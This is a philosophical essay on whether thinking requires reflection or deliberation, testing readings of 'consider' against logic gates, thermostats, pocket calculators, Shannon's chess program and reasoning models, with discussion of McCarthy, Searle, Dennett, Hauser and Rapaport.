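# Reflection as a Criterion for Thought: Can Consideration or Deliberation Settle Whether Machines Think?

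## What does it mean to say that thinking requires reflection?

The reflection criterion is the view in the philosophy of mind that something thinks only if it considers, deliberates or reflects. People most often appeal to it when they argue about computers. The criterion concerns what kind of process counts as thought, not how well a machine performs, so someone who holds it can grant that a program plays better chess than any human and still deny that the program thinks.

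In a typical exchange, one speaker says that a machine cannot think because it never considers anything and only turns inputs into outputs. The other asks whether a logic gate, one of the elementary circuits inside a digital computer, considers its inputs. The gate's output depends on its inputs, so it seems fair to say that the gate takes them into account. The first speaker replies that this is not what "consider" means, but has not yet explained what it does mean.

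### The dictionary circle

Dictionaries are of limited help here because they define *think*, *consider* and *reflect* in terms of one another. Dictionary.com defines *think* as "to consider, judge, or believe", *consider* as "to think deliberately or carefully; reflect", and *reflect* as "to think, ponder, or meditate". Merriam-Webster's first sense of *consider* is "to think about carefully", and its full definition of the verb without an object is "reflect, deliberate". It defines *reflect* as "to think quietly and calmly" and, in another sense, as "realize, consider".

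Defining words by one another is acceptable in a dictionary, because its readers already know most of the words. But a speaker who explains considering as reflecting has only replaced one word with another that needs the same explanation.

But the adverbs in these entries, "carefully", "quietly" and "calmly", describe a manner of thinking. If considering is thinking with care, then careless thinking is still thinking, and the rule that nothing thinks unless it considers would make all thinking depend on one variety of it. The entry for "think" also lists "judge" and "believe" as alternatives to "consider". Ordinary usage therefore gives the strict criterion little support, though this does not refute it, since usage may be a poor guide to what thought is.

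Merriam-Webster also lists "to take into account" as a sense of "consider", and illustrates it with a court that has to consider a defendant's age. A judge could do this by deliberating over the age for a week, or by looking up the sentence in a table that has a column for age. Because the lookup is enough, even a logic gate could be said to consider its inputs in this sense.

### Dewey, Locke and Hobbes

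Philosophers have defined these words more precisely, but not all in the same way. In *How We Think*, a book about training thought in schools, John Dewey (1910) ordered the senses of "thought" from wide to narrow. In the widest sense, a thought is anything that goes through someone's head, including daydreams. A narrower sense excludes whatever the person directly sees or hears. A still narrower sense covers only beliefs that rest on some ground. Dewey divided these into beliefs that people accept without examining the grounds and beliefs whose grounds they have examined. He counted only the second kind as reflective thought, which he defined as "active, persistent, and careful consideration of any belief or supposed form of knowledge" in view of what supports it and what follows from it.

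Dewey gives the example of a man out walking who notices that the air has turned cool. He thinks of rain, looks up, and sees a dark cloud. The man treats the coolness as evidence of rain. If a cloud had merely reminded him of a face, he would not have taken the cloud as a ground for believing in the face, and Dewey would not call that reflection. Dewey used "reflection" for careful, evidence-minded thought in general. Although his definition makes a belief the object of reflection, reflection need not be thought about thought, since the walker inspects the sky rather than his own mind.

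John Locke, in *Essay concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), had used the word differently, to mean "that notice which the mind takes of its own operations". In Locke's theory, all ideas come from sensation or reflection. Sensation supplies ideas of yellow, cold or sweet, and reflection supplies ideas of doubting, believing, reasoning and willing. In current terms, Lockean reflection yields second-order states, which are about other mental states, rather than first-order states, which are about the world. This sense fits the Latin root of "reflect", which means "to bend back".

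Locke also thought that reflection develops late, and more in some people than in others. Children are occupied with the world around them, and some adults hardly ever pay attention to what happens in their own minds. He compared such people to a man who walks past a clock every day but has only a confused idea of its parts because he has never studied them. He still held that children think, and that they think more as their senses give them more to think about.

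In the same book's chapter on perception, though, Locke remarked that "thinking", in proper English, means an operation in which the mind is active and "with some degree of voluntary attention, considers anything". This is close to the first speaker's position in the exchange above. But Locke wrote "considers", and attending to a thing is much less than noticing one's own mental operations.

Thomas Hobbes required even less for deliberation in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). When a person considers an action, its good and bad consequences come to mind one after another, and the person feels appetite, aversion, hope and fear in alternation. Hobbes defined deliberation as the whole series of these feelings, up to the point where the person either acts or comes to think the action impossible. He defined the will as the last appetite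 or aversion before the act. Since other creatures have the same alternation of feelings, he concluded that "beasts also deliberate". On this account, a dog deliberates when it wants the meat on the table but fears being shouted at again. Hobbes still allowed for skill, since he held that whoever sees furthest along the chain of consequences deliberates best.

The dog need not reflect in Locke's sense, and Dewey's walker need not feel torn in Hobbes's.

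### Five readings of the criterion

The list below names the five main things people may mean when they say that thinking requires reflection. It was drawn up for this report and is not an established taxonomy. The subject could be divided differently, and some real arguments fall under two of the entries.

On the input-dependence reading, considering something means having an output that depends on it. An output depends on an input if changing that input alone can change the output. For example, an insurer's price formula considers the driver's age if a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same car, address and record get different quotes, even if nobody at the insurer thinks about either driver.

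The option-comparison reading requires more than a dependence. On this reading, to consider is to represent several options, evaluate the expected outcome of each, and choose based on those evaluations. A commuter does this when she pictures the bus ride and the bicycle ride, guesses how late or how wet each would leave her, and takes the bus. Hobbes's account leans toward this reading because it includes foresight of consequences, although he described deliberation as a contest among passions, not a calculation.

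On the self-monitoring reading, to reflect is to track one's own states or processes and adjust them accordingly. A student does this when he reaches the bottom of a page, realises that he has taken in none of it, and goes back to the top. He has noticed a fact about his own reading rather than about the book's subject. This view descends from Locke's account of reflection as the mind's notice of its own operations, but Locke wanted reflection to supply ideas of those operations, while the self-monitoring reading requires only tracking and adjustment.

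On the reasons reading, to reflect is to treat a consideration as a reason for a conclusion or an action. Suppose one juror sees a receipt that places the defendant in another town and takes it to support an acquittal. A second juror also leans towards acquittal, but only because the defendant's good suit has influenced him without his knowing it. Something in the courtroom affected both jurors, but only the first treated it as a reason. Dewey's walker also reflects in this sense.

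The last reading is the conscious one, on which considering something means pondering it consciously, so that there is something it is like to do it. An everyday example is lying awake at night thinking about whether to accept a job in another city. A solution that came to someone in the shower the next morning would not count as considered in this sense, however much unnoticed work the brain had done to produce it. Dewey called reflective thought a conscious and voluntary effort, so he may have meant this as well as the examination of grounds.

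A single human episode can satisfy all five readings, which probably explains why people seldom distinguish them. In the job offer example, the woman's answer depends on the salary. She imagines both cities and compares how life would go in each. She notices that yesterday's quarrel with her manager is affecting her judgement, and puts the decision off for a week. She treats her father's illness as a reason to stay. She is awake and aware throughout. If asked whether she considered the offer, she can say yes without choosing a reading. For a machine, the answer may depend on the reading, because a device may satisfy one and plainly fail another.

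### Four kinds of machine

Four kinds of machine come up again and again in arguments of this sort.

A logic gate is a small electronic circuit whose inputs and output are each at one of two voltage levels, which engineers read as 0 and 1. A fixed rule determines the output from the inputs. For example, an AND gate with two inputs outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room has warmed up. In many older models, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms until it breaks an electrical contact. The thermostat is part of a feedback loop, since the heat it turns on changes the temperature it responds to next.

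A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings. Developers run an automatic procedure that tunes those settings on large amounts of text until the network predicts the next word or word fragment well. To write, the model picks a likely word or fragment, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long text before it answers. This text, called the reasoning trace, may contain trial calculations, a change of plan, or a remark that an earlier step was wrong. When the model generates its answer, its input includes both the question and the trace, so the answer can depend on either.

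Locke discussed an early example of such a case, the sensitive plants, which move briskly when touched. He attributed the movement to bare mechanism, no different in kind from the shortening of a rope when it gets wet, and denied that the plants have sensations or receive ideas. He evidently did not think that responding to an input was enough even for perception.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely valuable

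To say that thinking requires reflection is to say that reflection is necessary for thought, so whatever thinks also reflects. This differs from the claim that reflection is sufficient for thought, which would mean that whatever reflects also thinks. A more modest position is that reflection marks one especially valuable kind of thought and that other kinds don't need it. Dewey held something like this view. He called reflective thought "thought in its eulogistic and emphatic sense", which praises one kind while still counting the others as thought. He added that the kinds shade into one another.

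A thinker that does not reflect would refute the claim that reflection is necessary for thought. An obvious candidate is a person who recognises a friend's face across the street without pondering anything. The claim that reflection is sufficient for thought would be false if something could reflect without thinking. The modest position is compatible with both cases, but its defenders have to show that reflection does something useful, such as catching errors.

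The first speaker argues that whatever thinks considers things, and that machines do not consider things, so machines do not think. The argument is valid. At first sight, the question about the logic gate does not challenge it, because the argument makes considering things a necessary condition for thinking, not a sufficient one. Even if a gate considers its inputs, that does not make it a thinker, just as breathing is necessary for being a mammal but does not make a frog a mammal.

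The question challenges the second premise, that machines consider nothing. That premise is false on the input-dependence reading, so the first speaker has to name a stricter one. Each stricter reading makes the second premise more plausible but puts the first at greater risk, since fewer human thoughts will satisfy it. The argument works only if both premises are true on the same reading. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, argues that no such reading is available, at least for a calculator, because standards that exclude the calculator either exclude people too or are impossible to verify in anyone except, perhaps, oneself.

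Enthusiasts for machine thought can make the opposite mistake. They may infer that a reasoning model reflects, and therefore thinks, because it writes "let me reconsider". The step from reflecting to thinking assumes that reflection is sufficient for thought, but someone who says that thinking requires reflection claims only that it is necessary.

### Performing an act and having a capacity

The demand for reflection is also ambiguous in a way that matters for human beings. It may mean that an act of reflection must accompany every thought, or only that a thinker must be able to reflect, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. The Dictionary.com entry for *think* includes a sense that concerns ability, "to be capable of conscious thought", with the example sentence "man is the only animal that thinks". People keep this capacity while they are asleep, so their sleeping does not make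 the sentence false.

The act version is very demanding. A woman who says "Paris" the moment someone asks for the capital of France has not reflected, so on this version she has not thought. The act version also threatens a regress, because if reflection is itself a kind of thinking, it would seem to need a prior reflection of its own. The capacity version avoids the awkward conclusion that the woman has not thought, because she could have stopped to ask herself how she knew. It also counts as thinkers the adults in Locke who scarcely ever look inward, provided that they could.

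But there are different grades of capacity. A newborn cannot yet reflect in any of the more demanding senses, although she will normally grow into someone who can, while a sleeping accountant can reflect as soon as she wakes. A defender of the capacity version has to decide which of these is enough for thinking. If the newborn's potential is enough, it becomes harder to explain why a machine that further training would make reflective should not count as thinking too. If thinking requires the accountant's present ability, then infants do not think, which many people would find hard to accept.

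The distinction between the act and capacity versions matters in practice for reasoning models. Some developers let users shorten the reasoning trace or switch it off. With the trace off, the same network, with the same numerical settings, answers at once. On the act version, any case for calling the system a thinker because of its trace no longer applies to that answer. On the capacity version, the case may survive if producing the trace was reflection in the first place, and if an ability still belongs to the system when somebody else has to switch it on.

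## Does a logic gate or a thermostat decide?

The argument from simple devices applies a proposed definition of thinking to a machine that hardly anyone believes can think. In the version below, considering is enough for thinking under the definition, and "consider" is used in the input-dependence sense.

1. Whatever considers its inputs and settles on an output thinks.
2. To consider an input is to have an output that depends on it.
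3. An AND gate's output depends on both of its inputs, and the gate settles on one output for every pair of inputs.
4. So an AND gate considers its inputs and settles on an output.
5. So an AND gate thinks.

Anyone with a battery and a lamp can check the claim about the gate. The table gives the output for every pair of inputs, and then what happens to the output when only one input changes.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If only A changes | If only B changes |
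|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | stays 0 | stays 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | becomes 1 | stays 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | stays 0 | becomes 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | becomes 0 | becomes 0 |

Each input makes a difference in two of the four rows, which is more than the definition requires. When both inputs are 0, changing either one alone doesn't change the output, so a strict reader could say that the gate considers neither input in that row. The gate would still be thinking in the other three rows. The definition does exclude a few things, such as a circuit whose output is always 0.

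A thermostat passes too. Suppose it switches the heating on below 19.5°C, switches it off above 20.5°C, and leaves it as it is in between. At 20.0°C the heating is on if the room has warmed from 19.2°C, but off if it has cooled from 20.6°C. The output depends on what the thermostat did last as well as on the temperature, whereas an AND gate's output depends only on its current inputs. This may be why "decide" sounds a little more natural for a thermostat, which seems to stick to its choice. But engineers leave the gap between the two temperatures so that the boiler does not switch on and off every few minutes.

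### What the argument shows

The conclusion that a logic gate thinks follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. That the gate's output depends on its inputs is a fact about circuits. The remaining premises are that considering is enough for thinking and that considering only means responding to inputs. Together they define thinking far too loosely, since they would also count a rain barrel as thinking because its water level depends on the rain.

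The argument counts against a definition of thinking, but it does not show that no machine thinks. Similarly, a table has four legs, so "has four legs" is a bad definition of a dog, but this has no bearing on whether dogs exist. Computers consist largely of gates, but if one gate does not think, it doesn't follow that a billion of them connected in the right way do not, just as a single nerve cell's inability to think is no evidence that brains can't. The argument also fails to show that every machine thinks, because it counts a gate as thinking only under the definition that the critic wants to discredit.

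The four possible responses are to accept that the gate thinks, set a stricter standard for "consider", reject the definition, or treat thinking as a matter of degree. Accepting that the gate thinks is consistent, but it makes the definition much less informative. Someone who wanted to know whether a chess program thinks would learn only that its moves depend on its inputs, which she already knew. The writers who come closest to accepting this conclusion make narrower claims about thermostats having beliefs or calculators calculating.

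### McCarthy's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a simple thermostat can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. Likewise, the thermostat described above would hold the same belief at 20.0°C with the heating on in the morning and off later.

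McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information as it would about a human being, and useful if it helps someone work out how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. He also thought that a set of ascribed beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly with what the machine observes, and explain its behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller one is better, so a stone that never does anything gets no beliefs.

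The thermostat meets these criteria, though McCarthy admitted that the benefit is modest because anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning belief. The benefit grows when describing a range of thermostats, since they measure temperature in many different ways but the three beliefs apply to all of them. It also grows when something breaks. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house overheated, the mental vocabulary gave him a short list of faults to check. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

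He later compared the thermostat to the number one. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft for a popular magazine, he pointed out that nobody would need the concept of number if every collection had only one member, but that the number system works best when it includes the small cases. The thermostat is a similar limiting case, and a stone corresponds to zero. He preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, because a yes-or-no definition of mind that required most human qualities would exclude all the machines of his day and end the inquiry.

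McCarthy wrote in 1979 that the machines people had so far found it useful to build "rarely have beliefs about beliefs", although programs that reason about what they don't know would need them. On his account, a thermostat believes that the room is too hot, but not that it believes this. If he is right, and having a belief is enough for thinking, the thermostat thinks without reflection in Locke's sense. A defender of the reflection criterion can answer that a belief is a state and thinking is an activity, so something could have beliefs without ever thinking.

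It is less clear whether McCarthy's thermostat decides anything. He wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine had different intentions. If someone turns the dial down to 17°C, the heating no longer comes on when the room is at 19°C, so the thermostat passes if its dial setting counts as an intention. But in his sketch of intention, a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. The thermostat's three beliefs are all about the room, not about what it will do. McCarthy did not work through this case, and his paper makes a better argument that thermostats have beliefs than that they make decisions.

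The case that a logic gate decides is even weaker than the case for a thermostat. McCarthy denied that complexity alone brings beliefs, since cars are more complex than thermostats but it is hard to find beliefs to ascribe to them. He thought the same might be true of a computer's hardware without its program, and a single AND gate is a very small piece of such hardware.

### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacked McCarthy's claim. His main target was strong AI, the thesis that a computer would understand things simply by running the right program. Searle held that people speak of what a door or a thermostat "knows" because tools extend human purposes, and that such metaphors prove nothing. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so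 any theory that implies otherwise is false.

This rejects the definition, and Searle said he was asserting the point without arguing for it. He did add in its favour that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant, and that nothing about a thermostat can be described in these ways. He also warned that if thermostats have beliefs, then mind is everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

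McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs. Telephones and light switches do not qualify, he argued, because people can express what they know about them without ascribing beliefs to them. A thermostat sometimes qualifies, as when an adult tells a child that a candle held under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child correctly predicts that the furnace will turn off.

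McCarthy is right that his criteria exclude stones and probably cars. But his candle example shows only that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is useful. Whether it is legitimate depends on whether the ascription expresses the same information about a thermostat as it would about a person, and here Searle has a point. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a jumper, complain, or be surprised when the thermometer reads 25°C, but a thermostat that "believes" this can be expected only to signal the furnace. McCarthy granted that the thermostat need not understand the concept of "too cold", and that the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to human language rather than to the device.

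Searle denied that thermostats have beliefs, but he held that machines can think. In his view, only machines think, namely brains and any other machines with equivalent causal powers. He denied only that running a program could be enough for thought by itself. He therefore rejected the loose definition without concluding that artefacts cannot think, a conclusion that the argument from simple devices does not support.

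### Dennett's richer thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. In what he calls the intentional strategy, we predict what something will do by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He holds that anything is a genuine believer if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour this way.

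The obvious worry is that everything passes. Dennett raises it with the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, and the beliefs were invented to fit. The same complaint applies to an AND gate. One could say that it wants to output 1 only when it believes that both inputs are 1, but this predicts nothing beyond the four rows of its truth table.

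The thermostat is a slightly better candidate than the logic gate, though Dennett thinks even the standard description attributes too much to it. It has no concept of heat or a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it has a state meaning that something is too much of this or that. People take the state to be about the temperature of a particular room only because someone installed the thermostat there.

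Dennett then imagines improving the device. He gives it an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that it can be told how cold it is. He adds enough geography for it to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition creates more connections among its internal states, which can follow from other states and serve as premises for further ones. It also becomes harder to use the device for anything except keeping a building warm, so its states could be about fewer things. Eventually, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room, although there is "no magic moment" at which it acquires them.

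This answers the argument from simple devices better than a bare appeal to degrees does, because it specifies what increases. It does not settle whether the richer thermostat deliberates. An engineer could build a thermostat that predicts tomorrow's temperature or checks its own sensor, and each feature would need its own test. Dennett also warns that the differences of degree are so enormous that understanding how a simple thermostat works gives very little idea of how a human being works.

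### Hauser's calculator

The same dispute can be run with a device whose ordinary job sounds much more like thinking. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, reprint an exchange from a philosophy meeting in Chicago in April 1991. Larry Hauser called his calculator Cal and argued as follows:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

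Hauser used "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic, including percentages and square roots. His first premise is that whatever calculates thinks. He did not mean that all thinkers calculate, since his cat knew where her food bowl was but couldn't add. His argument is harder to dismiss than the one about the gate because it doesn't require stretching the meaning of a word such as "consider", and teachers do treat a child doing sums as thinking.

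Most of Hauser's paper defends the second premise against critics who say that Cal only seems to calculate. He insists that they also apply any standard they propose to people, and he tries to show that each standard then either excludes people or cannot be checked in anyone but oneself.

The complaint that computers do only what people tell them to do assumes that people are free in a way computers are not. If the evidence for human freedom is an inner feeling, nobody can verify that anyone else is free, and if that feeling is not good evidence, nobody can be sure even of their own freedom. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who commented on the paper, agreed and added that humans too are limited by their physical make-up. He also pointed out that calculators can do things their manuals don't mention. On many models, pressing the multiplication key once and then the equals key repeatedly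 raises a number to higher powers.

The philosopher Fred Dretske objected that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer because they lack the right causal links to things in the world. Hauser replied that if words had meaning for someone only through sight or hearing, many of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant little or nothing to her, since she was deaf and blind. He added that nobody sees or hears the number two. He suggested that a calculator could connect its numerals to the world by counting key presses. Rapaport doubted that Cal can count key presses, but thought the connection between its buttons and its internal states was enough of a link.

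Hauser had the most trouble with the complaint that Cal can do only one thing, whereas a mind has many connected abilities. He replied by imagining a laptop, Sparky, that runs the same addition procedure as Cal. Sparky's ability to run other programs would be an odd reason to say that it calculates and Cal doesn't. This reply is a good defence of "Cal calculates" but a weaker one of "Cal thinks", because an ability may count as thinking only when it is connected to others. Rapaport said that even Sparky's programs are not connected in the right way, and he didn't count word processing as a mental ability.

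### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport accepted that Cal calculates but disputed what follows. In a minimal sense, to think is to exhibit at least one mental ability. Cal thinks in that sense, but Rapaport called this result "unastounding" and compared it to saying that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepted in a very weak sense. In a maximal sense, to think is to exhibit all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for that, so "calculating is thinking" is false in this sense. Cal cannot set itself problems or interpret its own answers.

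Part of the dispute was over whether something must do everything listed in a definition of "think" to count as thinking. Hauser cited Webster's New Collegiate Dictionary, which lists fourteen verbs under "think", including *judge*, *consider*, *infer*, *reflect* and *decide*. He also cited Descartes, who described a thinking thing as one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and perceives. Hauser took "think" to be a general term for any of these activities, so doing one of them is enough. Rapaport replied that such definitions are conjunctive, meaning that a thinker must do everything on the list. On that reading, Hauser's argument works only if "and" is changed to "or".

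Rapaport is probably right about Descartes, and Hauser conceded that Descartes meant a mind to have the whole set. But Hauser's reading of the dictionary is more natural, because Dictionary.com joins its verbs for *think* with "or". We would say that a woman who had just inferred that the shop was shut had been thinking, even if she hadn't surmised or resolved anything. Rapaport's safer objection is that a dictionary records usage and should carry no weight in a philosophical argument.

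If one verb is enough, reflecting is only one of fourteen ways to think, and the dictionary gives no reason to make it a condition of the other thirteen. But Cal does not automatically count as thinking on Hauser's reading. *Calculate* is not among the verbs he lists, so Cal would have to qualify under another one, perhaps *determine* or *reason*. Those verbs have loose senses too. A thermostat "determines" whether the room is below 19.5°C, so the original argument arises again.

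Rapaport concluded that thinking comes in degrees, with humans at one end and calculators nearer the other. To find the lower end, he imagined simpler and simpler calculators. One can only add, and another can add only 2 and 3. The next is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back, followed by a sheet of paper with the whole sum written on it. He suspected that the boundary lies between devices that run a procedure and texts that record one, but he wasn't sure.

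Hauser objected that a difference of degree is not a difference of meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. He added that if thinking means being able to pass for human in conversation, then cats, dogs and chimpanzees don't think either. His objection to a second meaning is a good one, but Rapaport doesn't need a second meaning if "thinks" works like "is rich" rather than like "contains water". A man with one dollar and a billionaire both have money, but only the billionaire is rich. Similarly, Cal could have one ability that contributes to thinking without having enough such abilities to count as a thinker. Ordinary usage does not settle which comparison is better. People readily say that a dog is thinking about its dinner, but they hesitate to say that a calculator thinks, even when it is better at arithmetic than they are.

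### The conscious reading and other minds

Reading "consider" as conscious pondering excludes the logic gate more quickly. An AND gate almost certainly does no conscious pondering, and presumably neither does a thermostat or a pocket calculator. Of all the ways to strengthen "consider", this one is closest to what people often mean when they say that a machine is only going through the motions.

Hauser replied that nobody can observe whether anyone or anything else is conscious. If people relied on consciousness to decide who thinks, they would have to doubt whether their neighbours think. They don't, and shouldn't, so he concluded that they must use some other standard. Philosophers call this the reply from other minds.

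Alan Turing had given a similar answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The year before, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this demand, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that another man thinks only by being that man. He expected Jefferson to accept a question-and-answer test rather than this conclusion, and he proposed such a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. Turing agreed that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved first.

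The reply works well against someone who demands direct proof of consciousness from a machine but takes it for granted in people. It does not show that thinking can occur without consciousness. How people recognise a thing and what the thing is are separate questions. A forged banknote that no cashier can detect is still a forgery, because whether a note is genuine depends on who printed it. Searle made much the same point against the reply. He was asking what people attribute to one another when they attribute thought, not how they know that others think.

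Treating people and machines equally also does not require equal confidence about them. Each person knows that they themselves are conscious, and other people have the same kind of nervous system and behave in similar ways. This evidence is indirect and philosophers argue about its strength, but a logic gate has neither the behaviour nor the nervous system. For apes and dogs, Searle cited both their behaviour and the fact that they are made of much the same stuff as people. This makes resemblance to humans the working standard in place of consciousness, as Hauser could object, but a working standard can be evidence of something without being the same thing, as a temperature chart is for an infection.

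Rapaport, who doubted that thinking requires conscious experience, compared two cases. In the first, he adds two numbers in his head while his calculator adds the same two. There are two processes, and at least the one in his head comes with experience. In the second, he has never learned to add and only follows instructions for using the calculator. He argued that he would still be adding, although he could say that he didn't know how to add. He asked whether this second case involves any experience of adding, or whether one should say only that adding is taking place. He thought calculating probably doesn't require experience, but saw no evidence that would settle the matter.

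The conscious reading has a drawback when applied to people, because it excludes the unnoticed work behind a solution that comes to someone in the shower. A defender can accept this and say that only the person's struggle with the problem the night before was thinking. But if the unnoticed work used the same steps as the struggle and got further, the defender has to explain why only the steps the person was aware of count as thinking.

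## Is comparing possible outcomes enough for deliberation?

One can set a stricter standard than the AND gate's without appealing to consciousness by asking whether a device compares its options before it acts. On this option-comparison reading, deliberation requires a set of options, a model that predicts the outcome of each, an evaluation of those outcomes, and a choice that depends on the evaluation. A man who always orders the first dish on the menu has options and makes a choice, but he has not deliberated in this sense, because he would have ordered the first dish whatever it was.

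### Shannon's chess program

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described how a general-purpose computer could play the game. His design has four parts. One sub-program lists the legal moves, another works out the position each move would produce, and a third scores that position. A master program then compares the scores and selects a move. The score is mainly the total value of the pieces, with a queen worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Smaller terms add points for mobility and subtract them for weak pawns.

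Because the opponent replies, the program must look at least one move further. For each move White could make, it finds the Black reply that gives White the lowest score. It then chooses the move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. White plays the move that leads to +1, even if one of the others would win a queen against a careless opponent.

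A chess machine plays badly without a way to evaluate positions. It can still play legal chess by choosing at random, using only the sub-programs that list and try out moves. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and could usually checkmate it in four or five moves. The random player has options, and it constructs the next position to check that a move is legal, but the position doesn't affect which legal move it chooses.

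Shannon also used "decision" for one of the computer's basic orders, which compares the numbers in two memory boxes and jumps to a different part of the program if the first number isn't larger. This is a decision only in the sense that a thermostat decides. The chess program's choice of a move consists of many such jumps and additions, but no single jump compares the outcomes of two chess moves.

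In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, a version of his technical paper for a general audience, Shannon (1950) wrote that one sub-program lets the machine make a move "mentally", putting the word in quotation marks. He observed that the machine fits some psychologists' description of thinking as trying out possible solutions internally, evaluating the results and then acting on the best one. The program plainly fits if "internally" means "inside the machine", but if it means "in a mind", the description assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Shannon granted that the verdict might depend on whether people judge thinking by outward actions or by inner method. In the technical paper, he predicted that a good chess program would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

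One could narrow the notion of deliberation by pointing to how differently people play chess. A machine that examined every line three moves deep for each side would have to evaluate about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes even at a millionth of a second each. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, one of them examined 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing. But this is a difference in how many options are considered, and Shannon proposed a second program that would follow up mainly checks, captures and threats. Shannon also thought that masters know hundreds or thousands of standard situations, and that recognising one directs their calculation towards promising lines. If so, a master's deliberation starts from a selection that she did not deliberate about.

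### A thermostat that predicts

A much simpler device can have the same four parts. A thermostat could check the weather forecast at 4 a.m. and choose between preheating the house while the family sleeps, heating it when they get up, and doing nothing. For each option, it would predict the energy cost and the family's discomfort, add the two on a common scale, and choose the option with the lowest total.

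| Option | Energy cost | Discomfort | Total | Total if the energy price triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preheat | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Heat later | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At the normal price the thermostat preheats. At three times the price it does nothing, because 8 is the lowest total. If k is the price as a multiple of the normal one, the totals for preheating, heating later and doing nothing are 4k, 2k + 3 and 8, so the thermostat heats later when k is between 1.5 and 2.5.

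An ordinary thermostat would not respond to a price rise, because it follows a temperature threshold and does not predict what heating will cost or achieve. The option-comparison reading therefore excludes the ordinary thermostat but includes the predictive one. This improves on the input-dependence reading, which included both thermostats and the AND gate.

A few additions and a comparison may still seem too little to call deliberation. The philosopher Aaron Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, described a human-like agent design that combined reactive and deliberative mechanisms with a further layer, meta-management. In later work he distinguished proto-deliberative from fully deliberative systems. In a proto-deliberative system, two or more responses become active at once and one suppresses the rest. A hungry, frightened bird might need nothing more to end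 up either feeding or fleeing. A fully deliberative system can construct possible futures of several steps, hold more than one in memory, and compare them.

The predictive thermostat falls between these two. It does more than let rival impulses compete, because it assigns a number to how each morning would turn out. But its designer gave it the three options, and it can't invent a fourth, such as asking the family to wear jumpers. It also can't chain steps together, which Shannon's program can do, though only in chess.

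Somebody else chose the thermostat's values, deciding that a cold morning counts as 8 and a warm one as 0. This seems a poor reason to deny that it deliberates, because people often deliberate by standards that others have set. A loan officer who applies the bank's criteria to three applicants, and is not allowed to question them, still deliberates about which applicant should get the money. In other settings, people also deliberate about the standards themselves, as when they ask whether they have been caring too much about salary, and nothing in the thermostat corresponds to this.

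The reading fits deliberation about what to believe much less well. A juror deciding whether the defendant is guilty should weigh the evidence rather than compare the outcomes of believing and not believing that he is guilty. If she convinces herself that he is innocent because she would sleep better, she has compared two options by their expected results and chosen the better one, but she has not deliberated properly. At most, then, comparing outcomes is enough for deliberation about action.

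### Changing the value or the effect

If we can't look inside a device or an animal to see whether it contains a model and an evaluation, we can still change something that a comparison of outcomes would take into account and see whether the behaviour changes. The price rise was a test of this kind for the two thermostats. Shannon similarly noted that altering the coefficients in his program's scoring formula would change its style of play, so that it might play a more positional game.

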